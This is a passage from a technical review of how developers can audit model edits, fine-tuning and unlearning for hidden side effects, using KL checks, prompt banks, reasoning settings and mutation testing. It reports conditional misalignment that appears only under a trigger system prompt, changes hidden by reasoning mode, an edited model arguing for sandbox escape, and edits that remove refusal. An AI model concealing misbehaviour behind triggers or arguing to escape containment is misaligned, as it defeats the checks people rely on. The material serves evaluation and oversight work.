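A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, Kaplan stopped the model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. With no reasoning, self-interest fell by 21 points, and with 256 tokens it fell by 5. In most of these runs, the model hadn't finished reasoning when Kaplan cut it off.

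One explanation Kaplan considers is that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. A gap of 30 points is too large to be explained by a third possibility, that reasoning pushes every version close to a perfect score and leaves little room for differences to show. The model doesn't seem to have been planning bad answers and concealing them. In each version Kaplan examined, fewer than 2% of replies paired misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, although the labelling of the reasoning was coarse.

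With reasoning on, the one visible sign of change was how often the model used up its limit of 8,000 tokens before answering. The unmodified Qwen almost never did, but the 0% version did so at least once on 30% of the questions and the 100% version on 40%. This showed that fine-tuning had altered the model, though not whether the alteration was harmful. Kaplan's main experiments discarded these unfinished replies and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a fall of about 4 points became detectable at the 75% dose, so discarding unfinished replies and asking again had hidden part of the change.

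### Choosing prompts and settings

Tanveer's check missed a change because of its prompts, while Kaplan's test missed one because of its reasoning setting, so they need different remedies. Running Tanveer's eight prompts in more settings would not help if the behaviour still needs its trigger. Adding more self-interest questions with reasoning on would have narrowed Kaplan's interval around a small number without revealing the 30-point change.

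A developer who tests a model without a particular system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, can miss a change that the same questions would reveal with it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and computer code with security flaws. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to a standard set of general questions were misaligned. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for answers formatted as Python code, 25% of the answers to the same questions were misaligned.

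A result therefore applies to a set of prompts run in particular settings, including the system prompt, reasoning mode and length limit. This is also true of KL checks, because the developer has to decide whether the supplied text includes a system prompt and reasoning, and these choices affect what the models predict. Neither study measured KL in more than one reasoning mode, so we don't know whether a KL check would have exposed Kaplan's 75% model with reasoning on.

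The zero-failure bound applies only to the settings tested, just as it applies only to the languages tested, so running more prompts with reasoning on doesn't extend it to traffic with reasoning off. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models in both modes and reporting how long the model was allowed to reason.

How widely the reasoning result applies is unclear. Kaplan tested two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on two training topics, in chat format only, with a single training run for most doses. The questions also looked like test questions, which could matter for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan found no sign of this, as the questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less change than the others, but the study didn't include a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

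Evidence from other models is mixed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that turning reasoning on or off changed refusal rates by at most 1.5 points in four unmodified models. *SafeRBench* (2025) found larger effects in the Qwen3 family, where reasoning made the smallest and largest models less safe and the mid-sized ones safer. Neither study compared models before and after an edit. A setting that makes little difference to the original model may still matter in the edited one. In Kaplan's experiment, the version trained on correct answers gave no harmful medical advice in either mode, while the 75% version gave it twenty times as often with reasoning off as with reasoning on.

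## Audits of ordinary edits

Any side effects of an ordinary edit are unplanted, so nobody knows in advance where to look for them. The developer has to choose which questions to ask and how to score the answers, and either choice can hide real damage. Since 2022, researchers who edit facts in models have revised both the questions and the scoring after finding side effects that earlier tests had missed.

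### Neighbouring facts

A common test of specificity uses facts close to the edited one. It comes from CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false statements that Meng, Bau and colleagues published with ROME. An edit makes the model accept one of these statements, for example that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, when it is French. The edited model then completes sentences about other people whose mother tongue is French, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". These sentences are called neighbourhood prompts, and the neighbourhood score is the share of them on which the model gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

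The edited subject never appears in these prompts. In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore stated the edit before each one ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is"), in addition to measuring KL over the whole next-token distribution. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Score, original prompts | Score, edit stated first | KL, edit stated first, relative to original prompts |
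|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78% | 52% | – |
| Fine-tuned in one layer | 71% | 38% | 1.3 times |
| Edited with ROME | 76% | 14% | 22 times |
| Edited with MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 31 times |

On the original prompts, ROME and MEMIT seemed to do almost no harm and looked safer than fine-tuning. When the edit was stated before the prompt, both scored worse than fine-tuning. The unedited model also lost 26 points, possibly because language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so editing does not account for the whole drop. The gap to the unedited model is a fairer measure of damage, and for ROME it grew from 2 points to 38.

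The new prompts contributed more to this finding than the new measure did. On the original prompts, ROME's KL was about a fifth of fine-tuning's, so a developer who switched to KL but kept the old prompts would still have preferred ROME.

The published KL values are useful for comparing methods within the study, but they can't be compared with a threshold in nats. For ROME with the edit stated first, the published value is 0.000033, which would pass any threshold in use. But the average gap between the probabilities of the correct and the edited answer was 0.46 lower than in the unedited model, so at least 23 percentage points of probability must have moved on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean KL was then at least 2 × 0.23², or 0.106 nats. The published values are probably averages over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the default in PyTorch's KL function, although the paper's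 formula is a sum.

### KL compared with answer accuracy

Many studies still score specificity by whether the edited model gives the official answer to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues tested how informative this is. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the official answers to only about 33% of their ZsRE questions. They scored it separately on the questions it knew and the ones it didn't, using a common measure that feeds the model the official answer and counts how many of the answer's tokens it ranks first. The model scored 40.6% on the questions it knew and 37.6% on the others. Because the score hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer, it can't show much about whether an edit has destroyed that knowledge.

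They next made a series of edits whose disturbance they could control. They inserted 2,000 facts at once with MEMIT and varied the strength of its preservation penalty by a factor of 10,000:

| Measure on non-target questions | Unedited | Strongest penalty | Usual penalty | Weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, correct answer preferred | 89.3% | 89.7% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| CounterFact, top-1 agreement | 100% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 74.1% |
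| CounterFact, KL | 0 | 0.015 | 0.431 | 0.552 |
| ZsRE, answer tokens ranked first | 38.5% | 39.4% | 43.4% | 42.9% |
| ZsRE, top-1 agreement | 100% | 82.6% | 43.6% | 29.4% |
| ZsRE, KL | 0 | 0.046 | 0.659 | 1.032 |

On CounterFact, weakening the penalty lowered the answer score by less than 3 points, while the share of prompts whose top token changed rose from about 5% to 26%. On ZsRE, the edited models scored higher than the unedited one, perhaps because 2,000 edits in the benchmark's style had trained them to answer in that style. Someone who relied on this score would conclude that the edits had improved unrelated knowledge.

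On both benchmarks, KL and top-1 agreement ranked the five settings in the same order as the size of the disturbance (a Kendall rank correlation of 1). For the scores based on official answers, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.87. Liu and colleagues report these correlations as absolute values, which makes the ZsRE scores look better than they were, because those scores mostly rose as the disturbance grew.

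KL also ranked ten editing methods more consistently across the two benchmarks than the answer scores did. The correlation between the methods' ranks on CounterFact and their ranks on ZsRE was 0.75 for KL and 0.97 for top-1 agreement, but 0.28 and −0.09 for the answer scores. AlphaEdit scored about as well as MEMIT on official answers, but its KL was roughly 50% higher than MEMIT's on both benchmarks.

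These results support KL as a sensitive measure of disturbance, but the test favours it. The penalty acts on the outputs of edited layers, and the model computes its next-token predictions from those outputs, so KL could be expected to track the penalty. Nobody judged whether the edited models' answers had become worse for users. The experiment also doesn't support any particular list of prompts, because it compared measures on the same questions. Even a good measure can't detect a change that none of the questions trigger.

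### Comparing what the two models write

A KL value shows how much the predictions moved without showing what is different about the answers. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for differences that a person can read and check. They use three collections of prompts, or prompt banks. Persona has statements about personality, politics and goals in 135 categories. BOLD has the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, which the authors sorted by topic into 50 groups. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, in 15 groups. For each group, the procedure is as follows:

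1. Both models write short free-form replies to the same prompts.
2. A language model, GPT-5, reads 20 replies from each model and writes a hypothesis about how the two differ.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the hypothesis together with a reply to a prompt that GPT-5 hasn't seen. Without knowing which model wrote the reply, it gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the reply fits the original model.
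4. After the judge has scored a few hundred replies, half from each model, a statistical test checks whether replies from the original model tend to score higher.

The strength of a difference is its AUC, the probability that a random reply from the original model gets a higher score than a random reply from the edited one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the score separates the two models' replies perfectly.

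The test also has to account for the number of hypotheses. If an edit had changed nothing and each of 135 hypotheses had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets stricter thresholds so that, on average, at most 5% of the hypotheses that pass are false.

The first test of the procedure used differences created by telling a model to play one of 36 characters. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the character, even though the category of prompts about that character was excluded. On average, 65% of the remaining categories led to a correct identification, ranging from 88% for a character who wants to influence the world to 10% for one who opposes LGBTQ rights. The model rarely expressed opposition to LGBTQ rights even when instructed to. Other characters, such as a supporter of gun rights, were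 apparent mainly when the prompts touched on related subjects.

### Ten edited facts and one unlearned book series

Pope and colleagues then used ROME to make ten edits to Llama-3-8B, one after another. The edits gave new answers to ZsRE questions, for example that the theatre director Abel Seyler was living in Tirana when he died. They largely worked, raising the model's accuracy on the new answers from 36% to 98%. The study also examined a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives averages over three runs:

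| Prompt bank | Hypotheses tested | Validated after ROME | Mean AUC | Validated after unlearning | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0 | – |
| BOLD | 50 | 37 | 0.71 | 10 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.7 | 0.58 |

After the ten edits, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When completing a sentence about an entertainer, it tended to make the person a political figure. The drift plausibly came from the edited answers, which included Tirana, the capital of Albania, and Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. The model also replied to many personal statements with rating scales and diagnostic labels, as if it were giving a psychological questionnaire. Pope and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this from the question format of the edits.

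The usual way to score the Persona bank would have missed nearly all of this. It involves asking the model whether it agrees with a statement and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The ten edits changed the probability of agreeing by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. For statements about neuroticism, it changed by half a percentage point, yet the judge could tell the models' replies apart with an AUC of 0.73, because the original wrote about distress in the first person and the edited model wrote like a clinician. Across categories, the change in the yes/no score was almost uncorrelated with the AUC.

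Some of the differences sound more serious. On statements about escaping a sandbox (a restricted environment for running an AI system), the original model's replies discussed sandboxes as a safety tool, while the edited model's replies more often described them as imprisonment and argued for escape. But the AUC was only 0.58, which could mean a slight change in most replies or an obvious one in a few. A developer would need to read the replies before deciding how much this matters.

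For the unlearned model, no Persona hypothesis passed in any of the three runs, but on BOLD the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. A developer who ran only Persona would have found no side effects. Damage on BOLD makes sense because the unlearning had targeted named characters and places, and BOLD is full of named people and things.

The zero on Persona suggests that the procedure isn't prone to false positives, but it can miss small differences. The judge scored 400 replies for each hypothesis in the unlearning study. A single real difference among 135 hypotheses would have to meet the strictest threshold, and by the paper's formula it would need an AUC of about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of validation. The differences that passed on BOLD had an average AUC of 0.59. They could pass because the correction becomes less strict when many hypotheses have strong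 evidence. One or two differences of that size on Persona could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a widespread shift of that size probably would not have.

### How much weight the validated differences can bear

A validated hypothesis is a description that helps a judge tell two models apart. Hypotheses often combine several differences in tone and content, and the judge may rely on only one, so validation doesn't show that every clause is true. The 41 validated hypotheses also aren't necessarily 41 separate side effects, because GPT-5 wrote a hypothesis for each category, and a general habit such as the questionnaire style can produce a validated hypothesis in many categories.

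The counts also vary with the set-up. On Persona, the number validated after the ROME edits had a standard deviation of 12 across the three runs. The average over the three banks fell from about 29 to 14 with Gemini as the judge and to 17 with GPT-5-nano. Under all three judges, unlearning changed its model less than the ROME edits did.

The counts also can't be used to rank edits by harm. Pope and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had extensive further training on worked-out reasoning, a far larger intervention than editing ten facts. On BOLD, this produced only 25 validated differences, compared with 37 for ROME. But the judge scored 120 replies per hypothesis for the reasoning model and 200 for the ROME edits, so it was more likely to detect small differences after the edits.

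The evidence on fact editing comes from one model and one set of ten facts. Repeating the experiment with ten facts about another topic, such as Brazilian football, would show whether the drift follows the edited topics. The study compares written answers with yes/no scores, not KL, so it doesn't show whether a reference check would have rejected the edited model. A KL check at the first token would cover more than "Yes" and "No", and a check on a long supplied text would cover more still. But a developer would get only a number from either check and wouldn't learn that biographies now tend to drift to Albania.

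The procedure is cheap enough to use alongside KL. For the ROME edits, the language models that wrote and judged the hypotheses cost about ten cents per hypothesis, or roughly $20 for all 200. This excludes the cost of running the two models being compared.

### Edits that passed a check set in advance

Developers often choose an edit by trying many versions and discarding those that fail a check. Two studies from late 2026 did this and then measured things the check did not cover.

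Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, whose edits make models resist orders to lie, didn't use KL. Besides the limit on perplexity described earlier, they allowed only small losses of honesty on control questions. The edits that passed these checks also had the following effects across five models:

- **Knowledge:** accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama-3.1-8B.
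- **Following instructions:** on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a required format, scores fell by 6.2 points on average and by 12.0 on Phi-4-mini.
- **Legitimate fiction:** on 150 requests for stories, role-play and counterfactuals, compliance fell by 8 to 29 points on four of the models. The models mostly corrected the false statement the user wanted instead of refusing to write.

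The loss on fiction is the closest to the edit's target. Writing a false statement for a story resembles obeying an order to lie, so an edit that suppresses one can easily suppress the other. A prompt set of recipes and encyclopaedia passages would not test for this.

The average MMLU loss also understates how many answers changed. Among questions that the unedited models had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 12.9 points on average and by 32 on Llama. This measure doesn't count questions that an edited model newly gets right, and sampling the models' answers adds noise. But editing randomly chosen weights of similar magnitude lowered accuracy on these questions by only 3.4 points, so noise alone doesn't explain the fall.

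Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues added an extra check, a limit of 5 points on the MMLU loss, and chose the settings of every method again. Their edits' average lead over the best alternative on a benchmark of ordered lies rose from 6.6 points to 9.9, partly because the limit also weakened the alternatives.

The same method can reduce sexist answers when a prompt asks for them. For that application, the selection rules limited how much an edit could weaken a model's ability to follow harmless requests about style. The chosen edits met the limit on the questions used for selection, but the edited Llama and Qwen models followed such requests less often on new questions.

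Golnari and Sanei (2026) did limit KL divergence in *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?*. Their method changes a model's internal representations so that words in the same category, such as animals or tools, lie closer together. A second language model generates the proposed changes, and a formula writes them into the first model's weights one layer at a time. On 24 reference sentences, each edit could add at most 0.05 nats per token of KL divergence, and all the edits together at most 0.30. Perplexity on the same sentences could rise by at most 5%.

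In the six main runs, the method made 13 to 23 edits per model, and the total KL ended between 0.083 and 0.104. The edits were meant to alter the model's representations, so that change isn't a side effect, but it shows that a model's internal organisation can change measurably while KL stays within its limit. Accuracy on three benchmarks changed by at most 3 points, which is within sampling error for 200 questions per benchmark.

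Perplexity rose by 6.5% to 8.7% on 476 sentences that weren't used to choose the edits, more than the limit allowed on the 24 reference sentences. The rise was larger on the new sentences than on the reference sentences in 17 of 18 runs, counting those in which a fixed rule suggested some or all of the edits. Golnari and Sanei attribute this to choosing edits repeatedly against so few sentences. But every run used the same 24 reference sentences, so the runs aren't independent, and those sentences may have been less sensitive than most.

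The study also measured how much more probability each model assigned to a true completion than to a false one on 40 factual prompts. This margin shrank in all 18 runs, by up to 8.1%. But the number of prompts on which the true completion was more probable never changed, so a count of correct answers would have shown no effect.

Edits that pass separately can also fail together. In one comparison, Golnari and Sanei designed and tested every edit on the original model, then applied them all at once. All 28 edits that a fixed rule proposed for Qwen2.5-1.5B had individually passed the limit of 0.05 nats, so their KL values added up to at most 1.4. The combined KL was 5.0 to 5.6 nats per token, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, fell by 23 to 25 points. Changes to early layers alter the inputs of later ones, so edits to later layers no longer match the inputs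 they were designed for. Even without that problem, the KL of small edits grows with the square of their combined size, so when edits push predictions in the same direction, their combined KL exceeds the sum of their separate values. A developer who checks each edit in a series therefore still needs to compare the final model with the original.

Edits that remove refusal follow a similar pattern. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) selected such edits for low KL divergence on harmless prompts, but found that the edits still tended to lower TruthfulQA scores.

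### Broad and local side effects

How many prompts an audit needs depends on how widely a side effect spreads. Compression has broad side effects because it disturbs nearly every weight. In Singh's comparisons, a median of 12% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, 25 random questions have a 96% chance of including at least one changed answer. A small random sample can detect such changes if the developer compares individual answers instead of totals.

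A local side effect is harder to find by sampling. If BOLD's 50 groups were of equal size and an edit affected only one of them, eight random prompts from the bank would miss that group 85% of the time.

Results from Pope and colleagues show roughly where real edits fall between these extremes. They tested each validated hypothesis on replies from its own group and from other groups in the same bank. For the ROME edits, the mean AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA, so a difference found in one group of questions usually showed up in the others. On BOLD it fell from 0.71 to 0.61, which suggests that those differences depended more on the topic. Ten edits to single facts therefore had some side effects well beyond those facts.

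Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour on unrelated subjects that can follow training on narrowly harmful material. It can appear on almost any topic, but it can be rare or depend on the setting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested a model trained mostly on insecure code. They measured a misalignment rate of 25% with the Python system prompt and less than 0.4% without a system prompt. For a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned reply, an auditor would need 11 replies at the 25% rate, but about 750 at 0.4%. In Kaplan's experiments, switching off the model's reasoning similarly exposed a hidden change.

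In several of these cases, the side effect resembled the material behind the edit. ROME's failures appeared when the prompt repeated the edited statement, the ten-fact model drifted towards places related to its new answers, and the model trained on insecure code misbehaved most when asked to write in a code format. It is therefore sensible to check for side effects using prompts that share the edit's topic, wording or format. A standard list of harmless prompts is likely to contain few such prompts.

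## Measuring which changes a prompt set would catch

Adding prompts that resemble the edit should make a reference check more sensitive, but a developer also needs a way to measure the improvement. Coverage and mutation score are both measures of the prompt set. Coverage measures how much of the model, or of the range of possible inputs, the prompts exercise. Mutation score measures how many deliberate changes to the model the check detects.

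### Neuron coverage

A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons

The measure dates from 2017, and most research on it concerns image models. Later versions split each neuron's usual range into intervals and count how many the tests reach, or count the neurons that the tests push outside the range seen in training.

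Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such criteria on language models, including Llama-2, BERT and T5. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set, using small changes such as misspellings. The changes in one copy left the model's answers the same, while those in the other caused wrong answers. If coverage reflected a test set's power to reveal errors, adding the error-causing texts should have raised it much more than adding the harmless ones. The difference was only 0.32%, so coverage rose mostly because the texts were new. In models of Llama-2's type, for example, the share of neurons pushed outside their training range rose by 21.6 points with the harmless texts and 22.1 points with the error-causing ones.

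Coverage was better at measuring variety. The researchers repeatedly altered a small sample of the texts to make large sets with little variety. Coverage ranked these sets and the original texts in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations (each a criterion with its settings, applied to one model). When they compared texts from one category with texts from two, coverage gave the expected order in 30 of 33. On Llama-2, doubling the number of texts within one category raised one measure from 31% to 33%, while adding texts from a second category instead raised it to 45%.

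A developer could therefore use neuron coverage to detect that a list of 1,000 prompts consists of variations on a few themes. It's harder to say how much coverage is enough, because the same 5,000 texts covered 97%, 60% and 37% of Llama-2's neurons at activation thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, respectively.

Ren and colleagues studied mistakes by a single model, while a reference check compares two, so their result may not carry over. But the algebra of edits gives a separate reason not to rely on neuron coverage. In the earlier example, the reference keys were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). In the layers that fact editors change, each entry of a key is one neuron's activation, so these two keys activate all three neurons and coverage is 100%. An edit in the direction (1, −1, 1) still leaves both outputs unchanged. To rule out such an edit, the keys must span the whole input space, a much stricter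 condition than activating every neuron once.

### Coverage of vocabulary, topics and settings

Coverage can also refer to a model's inputs or outputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and describes measures of internal states, inputs and outputs. It lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Input measures are easier to interpret because a gap in them often corresponds to a known blind spot.

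Vocabulary coverage is the share of the model's vocabulary that appears in the prompts. Eight prompts of 200 tokens cover at most 1.25% of a 128,000-token vocabulary, so they can leave most of the input embedding table untested.

Topic coverage depends on who writes the list of topics. A prompt set could include every topic in BOLD and still contain no computer code. One prompt per topic is also weak evidence about the rest of that topic, as the edit to the Louvre's location showed.

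Coverage of settings is the easiest to improve. Two reasoning modes, each with and without a system prompt, make four combinations. A developer who tests only one covers 25% of them and can reach 100% by running the same prompts in all four. In Kaplan's experiment, doing so would have revealed the 30-point change that appeared only with reasoning off.

### Coverage and fault detection in ordinary software

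Software engineers have long used coverage to estimate how well a test set finds faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) objected that some earlier studies had ignored the number of tests. A larger test set usually covers more code and finds more faults, so coverage and faults found can rise together even if coverage adds no information beyond the size of the test set.

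Never Work in Theory's 2021 summary quotes the paper as finding a moderate to high correlation between coverage and effectiveness when the researchers ignored test set size, but typically a low to moderate one among test sets of the same size. The second result is the relevant one for a developer choosing between two lists of 100 prompts.

A developer who has only one list has to judge it on its own. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that practitioners usually want to do just this and seldom compare test sets. Across many open-source projects, it found that statement coverage predicted fault detection better than more elaborate kinds of coverage did. Both studies measured fault detection with artificial faults, so their results depend on how well those faults represent real ones.

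Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but not as a quality target. The same advice applies to reference prompt sets. A set with no Welsh prompts has an obvious gap, but adding one Welsh prompt gives little assurance that an edit left the model's behavior in Welsh unchanged.

### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing directly measures how well a set of tests detects faults. The tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on all of them. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. A mutant that no test kills survives.

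Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A mutant gives it only on orders above $50. Tests with orders of $30 and $80 give the same result on both versions, so the mutant survives. The tester learns from this that no test uses an order of exactly $50, and adding one kills the mutant.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. A loop might count up from 0 in steps of one and stop when the counter equals 10. If the mutant stops when the counter is at least 10, no test can tell the two apart. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

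mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Even a perfect test set can't reach 100% if equivalent mutants stay in the count, as *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes. They are hard to remove because no algorithm can decide for every program whether a mutant is equivalent. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) leaves them in the count for ordinary code, on the grounds that they are usually a negligible share.

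Real faults are often more complicated than swapping one comparison for another. Mutation testing therefore relies on the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. In the shop example, the test at exactly $50 might also catch a more complex fault in the discount rule that appears at the same boundary, but it probably wouldn't catch a currency conversion error.

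The hypothesis can therefore hold for some kinds of fault but not others. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose probabilistic coupling, a method for assessing how well a set of test goals, such as mutants to kill, represents a given fault. The method also estimates the probability that a test set meeting those goals will detect the fault.

### Mutants of trained networks

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the method to neural networks in *DeepMutation*. They made some mutants by corrupting the training data or training program and retraining the model, and others by altering the trained model directly, which is much faster.

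They found that the usual score quickly becomes uninformative, because a single wrong answer kills a mutant and a large test set kills nearly all of them. Their alternative counts the categories in which the tests expose each mutant. If the tests expose each of ten mutants in only one of ten categories, the usual score is 100%, but the category-based score is 10%, because the tests cover 10 of the 100 mutant-category pairs. They also discarded mutants with very high error rates, because almost any test would detect those.

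Retraining produces a different model each time, even without a fault, so later researchers retrain each mutant several times and calculate a killing probability for every test input. This is the share of runs in which the original model answers correctly and the mutant doesn't. An input that exposes the mutant in three out of five runs has a killing probability of 0.6.

Killing probabilities also make it possible to measure whether a mutant resembles a real fault. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, define a mutant's realism as

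realism = Σ min(mutant, fault) / Σ max(mutant, fault)

where each sum runs over the test inputs and compares the two killing probabilities. Suppose a mutant's probabilities on two inputs are 1.0 and 0.2, and a real fault's are 0.4 and 0.8. The smaller values add up to 0.6 and the larger ones to 1.8, so realism is 0.33. A value of 1 would mean that the same inputs expose both equally often.

Most mutants scored lower than this example. For most ways of making them, median realism was between about 0.15 and 0.30. Realism was also largely unrelated to how hard a mutant was to kill, so a test set that catches difficult mutants hasn't necessarily been tried on realistic ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues kept only the kinds of mutant that often did well on both measures. On a separate collection of faults, this cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, which saved a lot of computation.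 But the share that did well on both measures rose only from 22% to 27%, and median realism barely changed.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, trained a network to predict how a fault in training would change a model's weights, so that they could make such mutants without retraining. They compared four kinds of mutant with 12 real faults, using the same measure of realism:

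| How the mutants were made | Median realism |
|---|---|
| Weight changes predicted by TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| Retraining with a deliberate fault | 0.130 |
| Random weight changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| Hand-designed changes to the trained model | 0.058 |

TensorMutation's lead over the hand-designed changes was statistically significant, but its leads over retraining and random changes were not. Its mutants were also typically milder than the real faults. All the models were small classifiers, so it isn't clear how realistic any of these methods would be for a language model.

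### Related work on language models

Nobody seems to have published a mutation score for a language model's reference prompt set. Two studies come close.

In *MILE*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculate mutation scores for test questions given to language models, without changing the weights. They put 20 worked examples in the prompt and create mutants by corrupting those examples, for instance by giving one the wrong label. Test sets drawn evenly from all categories tended to score higher than unbalanced ones. The score measures whether the questions reveal bad examples in the prompt, not whether they would detect a weight edit.

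Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a benchmark called TinyChange from 290 models with altered weights, 58 for each of five original models. They altered the weights by fine-tuning, removing some weights or adding random noise, at strengths ranging from barely noticeable to severe. They use the altered models to test methods for detecting when a company has changed the model behind an online service.

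They also graded 16 prompts by how often the measured difference between the original model and an altered copy exceeded the difference between two samples from the original. The average was about 91%. The shortest prompt, the single letter "x", scored only about 1 percentage point lower than the longest, which had 33 tokens.

"x" may still be a poor reference prompt for a weight edit. Fine-tuning and random noise alter weights throughout the model, so they slightly disturb almost any output. An edit to one fact may leave the response to "x" practically unchanged while altering answers about related people. Chauvin and colleagues also wanted to detect any change at all, whereas a developer who has just edited a model knows it has changed and needs to find out whether other behaviour changed enough to matter.

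### A procedure for reference prompts

A developer could combine these ideas into a mutation test for a reference prompt set:

1. Subtract the original weights from the edited ones. Record which layers changed, the size of each change and its rank, which is the number of independent directions it uses (one for a ROME edit).
2. Make a few hundred mutants of the original model that match the edit in layer, rank and size.
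3. Run the original and every mutant on a probe, a much larger and more varied set of prompts that someone has put together independently of the reference set. Set aside the mutants that show no meaningful change.
4. Run the actual reference check on every mutant, with the usual prompts, settings, averaging rule and threshold.
5. Among the mutants that changed behaviour, calculate the share that failed the check. This is the mutation score.
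6. Look at the probe prompts on which the surviving mutants differ from the original, and add prompts of the same kinds to the reference set.
7. Calculate the new score on fresh mutants.

Random weight changes are the simplest mutants for step 2, but they tend to disturb every prompt a little, while a ROME edit targets the key of one subject and may disturb a few prompts a lot. To test a check on ROME edits, the developer would therefore do better to use ROME to insert a few hundred other false statements, each into a fresh copy of the original model. For an edit made by fine-tuning, the developer could repeat the training with material on other topics.

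Mutants made with the same method as the edit also preserve what that method protects. Suppose a developer uses AlphaEdit, which protects keys from Wikipedia, and checks the result on Wikipedia passages. Mutants made with AlphaEdit would also leave those passages nearly unchanged, so many would pass the check even if they had altered other behaviour. The low mutation score would show that the check misses such changes, which the developer couldn't tell from the small KL on Wikipedia text.

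If the mutants are much larger than the real edit, the mutation score will be too high. Even training methods that look similar can change the weights by very different amounts. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes only low-rank changes, moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the detection methods they tested had trouble with small amounts of LoRA training. A developer could make each mutant at several sizes, as in TinyChange, to find out how small a change the check can detect.

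Step 3 requires a definition of meaningful change. Almost any change to the weights alters some probability in the tenth decimal place, so strictly equivalent mutants are rare, and a developer has to decide how large a difference counts. The definition should also exclude each mutant's own target. If a mutant was edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, a changed answer to that question isn't a side effect.

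A high mutation score is not useful if the check also rejects harmless edits. With a threshold of zero, nearly every mutant would fail and the score would be close to 100%. The developer should therefore also report how many mutants without a meaningful change failed the check, along with the result of a null test.

The KL values of surviving mutants help explain why they passed. If a mutant has a KL of 0.009 on the reference prompts and the limit is 0.01, a stricter limit might catch it. If its KL is practically zero, no usable limit would catch it, and the set needs different prompts.

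Some prompts are far more sensitive than others to small changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, study prompts on which the model's two leading tokens are almost tied. If a model always picks its top token, a tiny change to the weights can alter its answer to such a prompt, while its answers to most other prompts stay the same. KL also responds more strongly near a tie. When only two tokens matter, a small change *d* in the gap between their scores gives

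KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) d²

where *p* is the probability of one of them. For the same *d*, KL is about 25 times larger when *p* is 0.50 than when it is 0.99.

Adding near-ties is therefore an easy way to raise a mutation score, but it mostly makes the check more sensitive to changes that already affect the model's outputs on its prompts. If the surviving mutants behave differently only in Welsh, an English prompt with a near-tie won't reveal them. Near-ties can also turn rounding noise into apparent changes, so a developer who adds them should repeat the null test.

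Step 7 requires fresh mutants because the developer chose the new prompts to catch the old survivors. Testing the longer prompt list on the same mutants would overstate the improvement, just as testing an edit on the prompts used to select it understates the damage.

### A hypothetical example

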